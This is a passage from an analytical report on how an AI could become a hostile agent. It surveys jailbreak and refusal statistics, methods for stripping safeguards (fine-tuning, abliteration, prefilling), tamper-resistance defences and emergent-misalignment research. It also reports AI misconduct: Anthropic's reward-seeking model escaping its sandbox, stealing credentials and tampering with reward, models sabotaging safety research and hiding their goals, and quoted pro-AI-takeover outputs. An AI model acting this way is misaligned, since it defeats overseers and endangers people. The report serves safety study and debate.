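GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 did less well when the subject was a conspiracy theory or the undermining of human control, refusing only 15 to 20 per cent of the time. Someone who wanted propaganda for handing power to machines would have met few refusals from either. Kowal and colleagues measured only whether the models tried to persuade, because testing arguments for mass murder on real people would be unethical. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer models since.

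*Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026), a broader pilot from the counter-terrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism, covers nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, to requests for help with terrorism. The models refused outright 57 per cent of the time, and another 15 per cent of the time they objected but supplied the content anyway. Compliance rose from 17 per cent when the person asking stated a harmful purpose to 42 per cent when they claimed to be a researcher. The models refused about 80 per cent of requests about explosives, but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security, agentic planning and autonomous operations. A hostile agent would need help with the latter tasks at almost every step. However, each test was a single written question, and a model that describes an autonomous operation may not carry one out.

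In July 2026, shortly before the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K3, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the hosted version as an agent for their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Hadley reports that the model's guardrails did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security flaw. In one attempt it completed a simulated attack on a network, though the network had no defenders, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Security professionals also write exploits to find flaws before criminals do, so a model that will write them is less alarming than one that will recruit for mass murder.

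### Stripped models since 2023

Researchers showed in 2023 that fine-tuning can easily remove a model's refusals. Hadley recounts that one team removed the safety behaviour of a hosted commercial model by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for a few dollars. Another team spent less than $200 to cut the refusal rate to about 1 per cent in an open model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Researchers later found ways to suppress refusals without any training examples, by editing the weights directly. This method, called abliteration, has since worked on Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. It can damage a model's performance and tends to be harder to do on larger models.

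Few people now need to remove a model's refusals themselves. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards. Hadley's pilot included two such models, both from ordinary public repositories, and they complied with 89 and 100 per cent of the terrorism requests. If any compliant model will do, the premise that someone seeking to destroy humanity could obtain one is therefore the best supported of the five. The premise is weaker for the strongest models, because they are mostly hosted.

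### Compliance, skill and hostility

Talk of "uncensored" AI often runs together three different effects of fine-tuning:

- the model stops refusing harmful requests;
- it becomes better at harmful work;
- it acquires a hostile goal.

Malicious fine-tuning usually aims to make a model more compliant, more skilled, or both. A fraudster or a terrorist wants a model that follows orders, and one with its own plan to exterminate everyone would interfere with their aims. Removing a model's refusals does not normally make it hostile, although narrow training on bad examples sometimes makes a model malicious in general, an effect called emergent misalignment.

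In practice, too, a model willing to help with a harmful task may lack the skill to do so. The UK AI Security Institute tested 14 language models in 20,000 evaluations based on long, multi-step crimes. MLex's *UK testing finds text-based AI models offer little help for fraud, cybercrime* (2026) reports that the models gave little practical assistance with fraud, although uncensored open-weight models posed a higher risk than closed models with guardrails.

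### OpenAI's attack on its own model

OpenAI measured both effects before it released gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the finished model refused unsafe requests, which is of little use once anyone can retrain the model.

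OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software, the means to collect harmful data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build a model comparable to gpt-oss from scratch. They then acted as this attacker, using OpenAI's own methods of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. They left out a third risk that OpenAI tracks, AI that improves itself, because they judged gpt-oss to be far from dangerous in that area.

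Wallace and colleagues rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero while preserving its general abilities. They then trained it to improve its biology skills, using specialist questions and giving it a web browser. For cybersecurity, they used capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles where the goal is to find a hidden piece of text.

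Wallace and colleagues mainly compared their results with those of o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" level of risk. In biology, "High" means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse, and they also compared the results with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

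| Test | What the model had to do | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Answer questions on unwritten laboratory know-how | One point higher | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Find errors in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
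| TroubleshootingBench | Explain failed experiments that used unpublished protocols | Lower | Clearly higher |
| Four tests by the non-profit SecureBio | Answer questions on pathogens, virology and molecular biology | Similar on average | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |
| Professional capture-the-flag | Solve hard hacking puzzles | Lower | Not compared |
| Simulated networks | Chain many steps into a full attack | Both failed every one without hints | Not compared |

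Refusals can hide much of what a model can do. On the Gryphon test, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it would not answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the approximate expert score of 20 per cent. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and giving the model a browser. The model remained worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness.

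The original model never refused a cybersecurity test, so there were no refusals to remove. Training on 264 easier puzzles raised its score on the professional ones by less than the margin of error. It still misjudged time limits, mishandled its tools and abandoned promising approaches too soon. These are general failings in an agent, and they would have hampered a hostile agent built on the same model just as much. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 tries at each professional puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. That may be practical for someone privately searching public code for flaws, but on a live network so many failures would probably give an attacker away.

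OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss added little to the risk from models already available, and this result contributed to its decision to publish the weights. The company was judging its own product, but one flaw in the comparison made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals. Wallace and colleagues maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the rival models, which could therefore probably be made more dangerous than their scores indicate. For the same reason, the study probably understates how dangerous open-weight models already were. It may also understate the danger of gpt-oss, because the team used small training sets and simple scaffolds, and anyone who has the weights can now run them in a better scaffold.

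Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer reported such fine-tuning tests before release. Hadley knows of no major open release whose developer published an attempt to strip its own guardrails, which overlooks OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss but seems right about abliteration. The assessment of Kimi K3 covered the hosted model with its safety training in place, so its results are a lower bound on what a modified copy would do. The card for Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, an open-weight model from August 2026, describes training to refuse harmful requests and to confirm irreversible actions, but anyone who downloads the model can remove both kinds of training. The card also advertises that the model works with OpenClaw, the scaffold behind the agents on Moltbook.

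### Training models to resist tampering

A developer might try to build a model that resists retraining. Tamper-resistant training typically simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during development and adjusts the weights so that the attack has little effect. Other methods try to disrupt the model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, or to make the whole model deteriorate when someone fine-tunes it for harm.

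Inventors of these methods often report that their methods withstand thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one small update to the weights. Casper and colleagues find that when other researchers attack the same methods, the best hold for only several hundred steps. The longer-lasting methods tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

*TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering, tuning each attack to each model. Defences added during the later stages of training largely failed. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, used abliteration and prefilling (called prefix completion in Cui and colleagues' tests of hostile output) instead of fine-tuning. Against two prominent defences, these attacks succeeded between 16 and 96 per cent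 of the time, depending on the model and the set of requests. The defences had blocked only one way of getting at knowledge that was still in the weights. Kuo and colleagues propose also training models against abliteration. Doing so lowered the success of both abliteration and fine-tuning.

### Filtering what a model learns

*Deep Ignorance* instead keeps the dangerous knowledge out from the start. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove documents related to biological weapons. The filter first searched each document for suspicious terms. The stricter version removed every document with two or more such terms, which came to between 8 and 9 per cent of the documents. In the milder version, a small language model reviewed some of the flagged documents and put harmless ones back. Filtering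 took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

The filtered models did about as well as the others on general tests but much worse on questions about dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and military applications. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing material with 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (fragments of text). The models still knew far less than an unfiltered one, and they were more than ten times as resistant to this training as models with earlier defences.

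This is the best result so far for any defence of open weights, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, a tiny fraction of the budget that Wallace and colleagues assumed. O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker could run more steps at little expense. They expect good training data to be the main obstacle, since the collection they used, together with its test questions, cost over $200,000 to make. The models were also small, and the tests were mostly multiple-choice questions on fairly harmless stand-ins for weapons knowledge.

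Results elsewhere are less encouraging. OpenAI halved several biology datasets when training gpt-oss, yet Wallace and colleagues found it about as good at biology as o4-mini, a similar model without that reduction. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the research organisation GovAI, concludes that such measures slow adversaries down without blocking them, because anyone can fine-tune an open model on public data. It adds that language models can now help with the work.

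Two further limits matter more for a hostile agent. The first is that a filtered model can still use information it is given. The filtered models answered well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer, and an agent with a web browser can find such passages itself. Scrambling the model's processing of biology helped against this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if the material is so easy to find, a person could search for it without the model. That argument works for a human poisoner who wants a recipe, but it is less reassuring about an agent that carries out the search and the next steps unattended.

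The second is that filtering seems to remove knowledge but not inclinations. Models trained on data without toxic text were no more reliably resistant to producing it after an attack. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise facts depend on a small set of documents, while a tendency to be abusive or to go along with harmful requests needs no particular fact and can arise from almost anything. Willingness to adopt the goal of destroying humanity is plainly such an inclination. A perfectly filtered model might have no knowledge of pathogens and still accept the goal, then look for another way to pursue it. Cyberattack is an obvious candidate, and the knowledge attackers need for it overlaps closely with what defenders use.

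### The dispute over releasing weights

No defence yet survives a determined attacker, so the debate has moved to whether developers should publish weights at all. In August 2025, the UK AI Security Institute called open-weight systems vital to open research because they let many people look for faults and keep the market from concentrating in a few firms, but the same post described their safeguards as quick and cheap to remove.

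Safety research benefits from open weights. *Deep Ignorance* and *TamperBench* both depend on researchers being able to alter a model's weights, and Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model nearly as good as the best. Hadley, who argues more strongly than most for restricting stripped models, still considers open weights one of the most valuable developments in AI, because hospitals or governments can run a model under their own law without sending data to a foreign company. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, makes a geopolitical case for open weights. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2* quotes him as saying that the United States and its allies should lead the open-source AI ecosystem.

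Defenders of a particular release usually argue that its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what people can already download, is small. If three comparable models are already online, withholding a fourth protects nobody. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but it can justify a long series of releases whose small increases in risk add up to a total nobody would have accepted. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and say that developers should also weigh absolute risk. Their own comparison illustrates the problem, because gpt-oss became part of the baseline for whoever released the next model.

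Opponents of releasing model weights mainly argue that a release cannot be undone, whereas a developer that wrongly withholds a model can release it the following month. Open models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute regards this gap as time for defenders to fix weaknesses, using the strongest hosted models, before similar abilities spread without safeguards. Releasing a model early uses up some of that time.

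Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* proposes stricter conditions for more advanced models and, in future, making some weights available only to verified users. Hadley wants developers to try removing their own models' refusals before release and publish the results. If a highly capable model's guardrails can be removed, he suggests a controlled release or none. He would also place duties on companies that rent out computing power.

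Those companies matter because the largest models are far too big to run on a home computer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so a lone extremist who wanted to run it as a hostile agent would have to rent machines. The company renting them out could notice and refuse, as the host of a closed model could. Hadley doubts that this safeguard will last, since a provider in a permissive country could offer a copy with its refusals removed to anyone with an account. An extremist who settled for a smaller model would not need a provider.

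## Training hostility into a model

A model that no longer refuses harmful requests still needs its owner to tell it what to attack. Someone who controls its training could try to remove that need by making it hostile by default.

A trained disposition would need stability, breadth and coherence to drive a hostile agent. Stability means that it persists without instructions and survives changes of wording, orders to stop and further training. Breadth means that it appears in situations unlike the training examples. Coherence means that the model's actions match its words. A model that praises extermination but then competently organises a vaccination campaign has learned only to express hostility. Researchers in this field usually use "coherence" to mean that an answer makes sense, which this report calls intelligibility.

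### Hostile answers from insecure code

Researchers found the first evidence of emergent misalignment by accident. In 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. They used 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the assistant did not mention to the user, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*. The fine-tuned models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. When a researcher asked for three philosophical thoughts, the reply included "Humans should be enslaved by AI. AIs should rule the world," according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). Fortune (2025) reports that models also produced text advocating the eradication of the human race.

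About one in five of GPT-4o's answers to open-ended questions were villainous. These included advice to rob people for quick money, so fewer than one in five called for enslaving or eradicating humanity. The model still refused to give a recipe for napalm, which suggests that it had not simply stopped refusing harmful requests.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) recounts that the effect did not appear in the controls, which were trained on secure code or on insecure code presented as educational. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause it. The effect seems to depend on what the examples imply about the assistant, which is acting maliciously if it plants flaws in code for an unsuspecting user but not if it supplies flawed code for a class.

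Other teams have since produced emergent misalignment by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and even unpopular tastes in art and music. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and their co-authors asked why a model trained on bad medical advice also becomes harmful on other subjects. Hao and Andrews (2026) summarise the answer in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*: a generally misaligned model consistently achieves lower loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) on the narrow task than a model misaligned only on that task. A model that gives harmful advice only about medicine has to learn an exception for every other subject, which is more complicated than giving harmful advice about everything.

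In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice under several learning schedules, which vary the size of the updates over the course of training. They looked for a version that had learned the financial task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and did not find one. Across most of their models and datasets, misalignment grew as the loss on the training task fell. Someone who wanted a broadly harmful model would thus get much of the breadth without training for it separately.

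### A replication with eight models

Most of these studies used a few dozen test questions or fewer, and counted every kind of bad answer together. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control versions on the same prompts with well-behaved answers. They scored eight behaviours separately on 3,202 test items, leaving out items on the same subject as the training data.

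They express each change as a fraction of the room that the behaviour had to get worse:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model showed some behaviour in 10 per cent of its answers before fine-tuning and 28 per cent afterwards, the shift would be 0.2. A shift of 1 is the worst possible. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets. Its last column shows the change in the share of answers that made sense.

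| Model | All eight behaviours | Anti-human sentiment | Deception | Intelligible answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.462 | 0.641 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.354 | 0.446 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.235 | 0.408 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.241 | 0.587 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.254 | 0.583 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.244 | 0.334 | −12.9 |
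| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.066 | 0.425 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.005 | −0.1 |

The control versions hardly changed, so the harmful answers in the training data caused the shifts. Anti-human sentiment rose substantially in six of the eight models. However, Domingues and colleagues used prompts that targeted each behaviour, while Betley and colleagues had asked neutral questions. The anti-human score therefore measures how readily a model expresses anti-human views when a prompt raises the subject, which is weaker evidence of hostility than expressing them unprompted. The models trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on Betley and colleagues' original eight questions. The best-known demonstration of emergent misalignment thus did not replicate in these eight models, although neither of the two models that Betley and colleagues had fine-tuned was among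 them.

The two newest models changed least. Developers may have become better at preventing the effect, but Domingues and colleagues suggest a technical explanation for Qwen3.8-27B. They trained small add-ons to the models and left the original weights unchanged. Because of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual design, the add-on bypassed an important part of 48 of the model's 64 layers. An attacker who retrained the whole model might get a different result. Domingues and colleagues also trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so chance may explain some of the differences.

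The share of Qwen3-8B's answers that made sense fell by 26.5 percentage points after fine-tuning, and an agent with a drop that large would struggle with any job of more than a few steps. Ministral-3-14B, the most misaligned model, also lost almost seven points on tests of general ability. Some of its apparent malice may have been incompetence, since a judge can score a wrong answer as a harmful one.

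### How easily the effect disappears

Emergent misalignment meets part of the definition of stability, because nobody has to instruct the model to be malicious, but it does much worse on the rest. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) added one or a few random tokens to the end of the eight questions that Betley and colleagues had used. The meaning was almost unchanged, but the average "evilness" of a model's answers to the same question, on a scale of 0 to 100, varied by 51 to 74 points, depending on which of the four models was tested. An agent reads web pages, error messages and other incidental text at every step, so hostility this sensitive to wording could come and go many times within one run.

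The format of the training data mattered almost as much as its content. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as programming exercises, and insecure code as advice, without changing the substance. Training on the rewritten data reduced the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5 per cent.

Further training can also reverse the effect. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a small number of well-behaved examples seemed to erase the misalignment almost at once. The researchers traced most of this quick recovery to a difference in length between the good and bad answers. After evening out the lengths, they could repeatedly misalign and realign the models. Someone who keeps a hostile model on private machines need not worry about others retraining it, but could accidentally remove the hostility by fine-tuning the model on something useful, such as network administration.

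### A malevolent character trained on purpose

In most of this work, hostility was a side effect of training on something else. A person who wanted a hostile model could train for hostility directly, with methods that AI companies use to give their assistants a pleasant character. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open version of such a method in *Open Character Training* and used it to give three small open-weight models 11 characters. Most were harmless, such as the sarcastic and poetic characters, but one, called "misaligned", was a saboteur that hides malice behind apparently helpful advice.

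Each character began as a "constitution", a list of about ten first-person statements. A larger model answered a set of prompts in character, while a smaller model answered the same prompts normally. Training then taught the smaller model to prefer the in-character answers. Next, the smaller model produced 12,000 transcripts in which it wrote about its own beliefs and values or talked with another copy of itself. A final round of training on these transcripts was meant to fill in details missing from the constitution.

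Maiya and colleagues then tried to make the models drop their characters. They told the models, for example, to ignore any role-play and answer as their real selves, and used a separate program to identify which of the 11 characters had produced each answer. Models given a character only through a system prompt often went back to sounding like an ordinary assistant. The trained models stayed in character more reliably on average. In another test, the original model gave the first answer in a conversation and the trained model continued it. The program scored 0.95 out of 1 for recognising the character with two of the models and 0.86 with the third. Without the final round of training, the scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.84.

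This is better evidence of a stable disposition than anything from emergent misalignment. But the scores are averages over all 11 characters, and a program can recognise a sarcastic or rhyming answer much more easily than subtly harmful advice. The tests also covered only conversation. Nobody gave the saboteur model tools and an unsupervised job, so it is unknown whether its actions would match its words. All three models had fewer than ten billion parameters, and Maiya and colleagues did not report trying to train the characters away again.

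The saboteur also did worse on some tests. The Llama model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 67.4 to 53.9 per cent, and its score on a set of school science questions fell from 59.2 to 41.9. The Qwen model lost only 0.6 points on MMLU. Maiya and colleagues think the losses may show that the training worked, since the constitution told the model to give plausible but misleading information. A hostile agent with this habit may also mislead its owner or plant errors in its own notes and code.

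Maiya and colleagues restrict access to the risky characters, but they have published their code, and their method works with any constitution. A person with modest resources could therefore write a constitution about exterminating humanity and train a small model on it. The evidence suggests the model would keep up the character well in conversation.

### Anthropic's reward-seeking model

The most capable model known to have been misaligned on purpose came from Anthropic in August 2026. In *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI*, Tangermann (2026) says the company's researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model of the same class as its Claude Opus models in many environments that rewarded cheating. They considered it a plausible stand-in for what ordinary training might have produced if they had not worked to prevent and detect such cheating.

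The resulting model, nicknamed "Hacker-Opus", cheated on tests. In simulations it also broke out of its restricted environment, stole login credentials and attacked the systems of Anthropic and outside companies to get an answer key. It gave advice on building biological weapons and on a radioactive bomb designed to kill as many civilians as possible.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that the model would do things like help with a terrorist plot or "go rogue" and escape onto the internet only when the prompt said it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible in its environment. Without any sign of grading, it refused, like the normal Opus. This condition complicates the press coverage, which made it sound as if the model wanted people dead.

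Hacker-Opus's goal was therefore selfish, in the loose sense that it pursued high scores, but there is no good evidence that it was hostile. A model that secretly wanted to harm people would have the most reason to behave well while someone was checking its work, but Hacker-Opus behaved badly during those checks.

An earlier Anthropic experiment had a different result. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that a model's scores on every test of misalignment rose sharply at the point when it learned to cheat for reward. It sabotaged safety research and cooperated with hackers, although nobody had trained or told it to. When researchers asked about its goals, it gave a friendly answer but wrote in its hidden reasoning that its real goal was to maximise reward. Because a model's answers can contradict its reasoning in this way, researchers cannot rely on asking it about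 its goals.

It is unclear why cheating spread to other behaviour in one experiment but stayed within graded tasks in the other. Astral Codex Ten guesses that if a model can treat cheating as an acceptable way to get through its training, it may not behave like a villain elsewhere. The guess is based on the finding that training on insecure code did not lead to wider misbehaviour when the code was for a class. Nobody has tested this explanation on Hacker-Opus.

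Someone who wanted a hostile agent might choose a reward-seeking model because it acts competently over many steps, which no emergently misaligned model has been shown to do, and because its owner could tell it that a grader will score it on harm. But the model would then pursue the destruction of humanity only as a means to a high score, and could easily abandon that goal if it found another way to get one. Tangermann reports that Hacker-Opus was willing to tamper with its own reward function. An agent of this kind might well fake evidence of a massacre, since that would earn the same score for much less work.

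### Whether hostility is easier to install than good values

Researchers have spent years trying to give AI systems good values and still cannot confirm that they have succeeded. It would be worrying if hostility were much easier to train into them.

One argument that hostility is easier to train than good values is that almost any form of it will do, including lying, theft, sabotage or violence. A model with good values has to behave well in a vast range of situations, and a single serious lapse can count as failure. Turner, Soligo and colleagues' finding about loss fits this argument, because the model learns general misalignment more easily than one specific kind.

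The argument applies to harmful behaviour in general, but not to the goal of destroying humanity. A model that tells a bored user to try expired medication or recommends violence for quick money is harmful, but neither behaviour brings extinction closer. An agent that can competently pursue extinction for months is about as narrow a training target as one with good values, because it must be patient, accurate and honest with itself, and must avoid the many smaller harms that would attract attention.

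A separate argument is that training may only have to bring out a character the model learned from fiction and can already imitate, the murderous machine. Some direct support comes from research, listed by Hao and Andrews, that found an "evil persona" feature, a pattern of internal activity that is strong in emergently misaligned models.

Li and colleagues dispute that explanation. Before fine-tuning, they recorded each model's activations, the internal numbers that represent a prompt, and measured how far each test prompt's activations lay from the average for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the models gave their most evil answers to the test prompts closest to the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. If training had given the models a general villainous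 persona, distance should have mattered little, as it did in ordinary models told to be evil by a system prompt, where the average correlation was only −0.08.

The contrast is less clear than those averages suggest. For Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the correlation was −0.66 under an evil prompt and −0.65 after fine-tuning on insecure code, so it did not distinguish the two. For Gemma-3-27B, the correlation under the evil prompt was +0.69. Li and colleagues also averaged scores over up to 20 prompts at a time and picked the network layer where the relationship was strongest. Both choices probably make the relationship look stronger than it would for a single question. Their results are good evidence against a complete change of personality, but a villain character that appears only in familiar situations would produce a similar pattern.

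In the same experiment, a one-sentence system prompt telling the model to be evil produced answers with an average evilness of 49.9 across four models, compared with 27.7 after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code. An owner could use both methods together.

Zhang and colleagues raise another possibility, that harmful fine-tuning makes a model forget some of its safety training and return to patterns from its first stage of training. They fine-tuned models on chemistry answers that people had posted online. The most downvoted answers caused the most misalignment, but the most upvoted ones caused some too. Popular chemistry answers contain little malice, so forgetting seems a likelier explanation for that result than the model adopting a villainous character. However, the control versions in Domingues and colleagues' study barely changed, so forgetting can hardly explain all of the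 misalignment.

Models can also generalise broadly from training that has nothing to do with evil. Astral Codex Ten describes a follow-up in which researchers trained a model to give birds their 19th-century names. The model then began to express 19th-century opinions, such as that a woman's place is in the home. Some people who work on AI safety, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, took emergent misalignment as good news because it suggested that a few good examples might make a model good in general. Maiya and colleagues' results also suggest this, since they used the same procedure to train a loving character, a character devoted to human flourishing and a saboteur. They do not report that the saboteur took less training.

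The experiments on emergent misalignment cannot settle the comparison, because they all start from models that developers have already trained to behave well, and further training can worsen such a model's behavior much more than it can improve it.

A model trained to exterminate humanity may learn only to rant about it, which is the strongest reason to doubt that this goal is easy to install. Similarly, the coin-collecting agent learned to go to a place rather than to seek the coin. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) counts that agent among the famous cases of models that produce the right outputs for the wrong reasons. A trainer cannot repeatedly reward a model for actually destroying humanity and would have to use simulations or written plans instead, so the model might learn to produce whatever impresses the judge.

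In 2019, OpenAI researchers accidentally reversed the training of a language model. They were fine-tuning GPT-2 to write text that human raters liked when a code change flipped the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write what raters liked least. The raters had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to produce it fluently, and the researchers noticed only after training had finished. The incident suggests that reversed training produces whatever the original scoring penalised most, though people sometimes cite it as proof of the broader claim that an evil AI is one minus sign away from a good one. Reversing the training of a modern assistant would likewise produce the opposite of what its scoring rules reward, which might be insults, gibberish or dangerous advice, and would be a plan for human extinction only if the rules had somehow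 measured that.

### Observations that would separate the two views

On one view, training can give a model a real goal of harming humanity at little cost. On the other, it produces a model that talks like a villain and does nothing much about it. So far the second fits the published models better, but few researchers have run the tests that would tell them apart. Several would be feasible in a simulated environment with fake tools:

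- **An ordinary job with no mention of humanity.** Researchers could ask the model to maintain a company's servers for a simulated month. A model with a hostile goal should take extra steps that serve the goal and do not help with the job, such as copying itself or gaining access to a water plant. A model that has learned only a manner of speaking should do the job and perhaps make menacing remarks.
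- **A reason to keep quiet.** If the model learns that any sign of hostility will lead to its shutdown, a real goal gives it grounds for hiding its intentions and continuing in secret. A theatrical villain is more likely to carry on announcing them, or to drop the act altogether.
- **A blocked route.** When a harmful plan fails, a model that is pursuing an end should look for another way to reach it. One that is continuing a familiar story may repeat the same step or wander off, as ChaosGPT did.
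- **A hostile act that costs points.** Researchers could offer the model a high score for leaving people alone. Hacker-Opus would presumably take the score.

None of these would show whether hostility is easier to install than other goals. To test that, researchers would have to start from a model that has been through only the first stage of training and has not yet been taught to act as an assistant. They could train separate copies to harm people, to help them and to pursue something arbitrary, such as promoting chess, then count how many examples each goal needed and how much retraining it survived. If the model learned the chess goal as quickly as the hostile one, the villains in its training data would not be making hostility easier to install.

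## People and groups who would want humanity dead

A model becomes a hostile agent only if someone chooses to make it one, through a prompt or training. An omnicidal actor is a person or group that wants to kill all or nearly all humans. The first premise of the argument is true only if at least one such actor, or someone who wants AI to replace humanity, would act on that wish.

In *Agential Risks*, Torres (2016) criticized scholars of human extinction for studying dangerous technologies in detail but paying little attention to the people who might use them. A world of peaceful people with many doomsday weapons could be safer than a world of violent people with one. Torres therefore imagined a "doomsday button" within everyone's reach and asked who would press it on purpose. The paper also treats anyone who programs a superintelligent AI to be hostile as dangerous, even though the AI would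 do the killing.

People with the same motive can have different aims. Two environmentalists may both believe that humans are ruining the planet, but one may want humanity extinct while the other wants only to end industry. For a hostile agent, the aim matters more than the motive, because its maker writes the aim into the prompt, and the agent can pursue extinction without being told why anyone wants it.

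### Four motives

*Agential Risks* lists five kinds of agent: superintelligent AI, people with idiosyncratic grudges, ecoterrorists, religious terrorists and rogue states. A few months later, *Who would destroy the world?* (Torres, 2016) added people who hold an ethical theory called negative utilitarianism. *Who shapes global risk?* (FJehn, 2026) reports that by 2018 Torres had settled on four human motives.

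Apocalyptic believers think the world must be destroyed so that a better one can follow. FJehn's example is James Ellison, who led an American militia called The Covenant, the Sword, and the Arm of the Lord. He believed that Christ would return only after an apocalyptic race war, and that starting the war would therefore bring Christ back sooner.

Negative utilitarians hold that the purpose of morality is to reduce suffering. The philosopher R. N. Smart objected in 1958 that this seems to recommend killing everyone, since nobody can suffer if nobody exists. In *Existential Terrorism* (2023), Kallenborn and Ackerman wrote that they knew of no violent group that had adopted negative utilitarianism as a platform.

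Some radical environmentalists think the Earth would be better off without people. The Gaia Liberation Front calls humankind a "virus" in its manifesto and wants it gone. Most environmental movements are peaceful, and even the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement rejects violence and coercion.

Idiosyncratic actors have grievances or beliefs of their own. Eric Harris, one of the two teenagers who murdered 13 people at Columbine High School in 1999, wrote in his diaries that he wanted to kill mankind. Torres suspects this is the largest group.

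The button test is weak because its answers are guesses. Torres thinks that the Columbine killers would have pressed the button, and that James Lee, who took hostages at the Discovery Channel's building in 2010 and demanded that people stop having children, would "probably" have pressed one that sterilised everybody. Neither case involved such a choice. An angry diary is poor evidence of what its writer would do with a real button, and pressing a button takes much less commitment than working on a weapon for months.

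### Four aims, and why extinction is the rarest

Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, turned from motives to aims and distinguished four. The earlier literature has an example of each:

- killing a large part of humanity, as the Finnish activist Pentti Linkola had in mind when he said he would sacrifice himself to press a button if millions would die;
- destroying civilisation, which Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", wanted without having mass death as his goal;
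- triggering global violence or an apocalyptic war, as Ellison hoped to do;
- causing human extinction, the stated mission of the Gaia Liberation Front.

Some cases fall between these aims. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe RISE, a radical environmental group that planned to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened revolutionaries. RISE was omnicidal in that it wanted nearly everyone dead, but it did not want extinction. An agent that also killed the group's members would have defeated its purpose.

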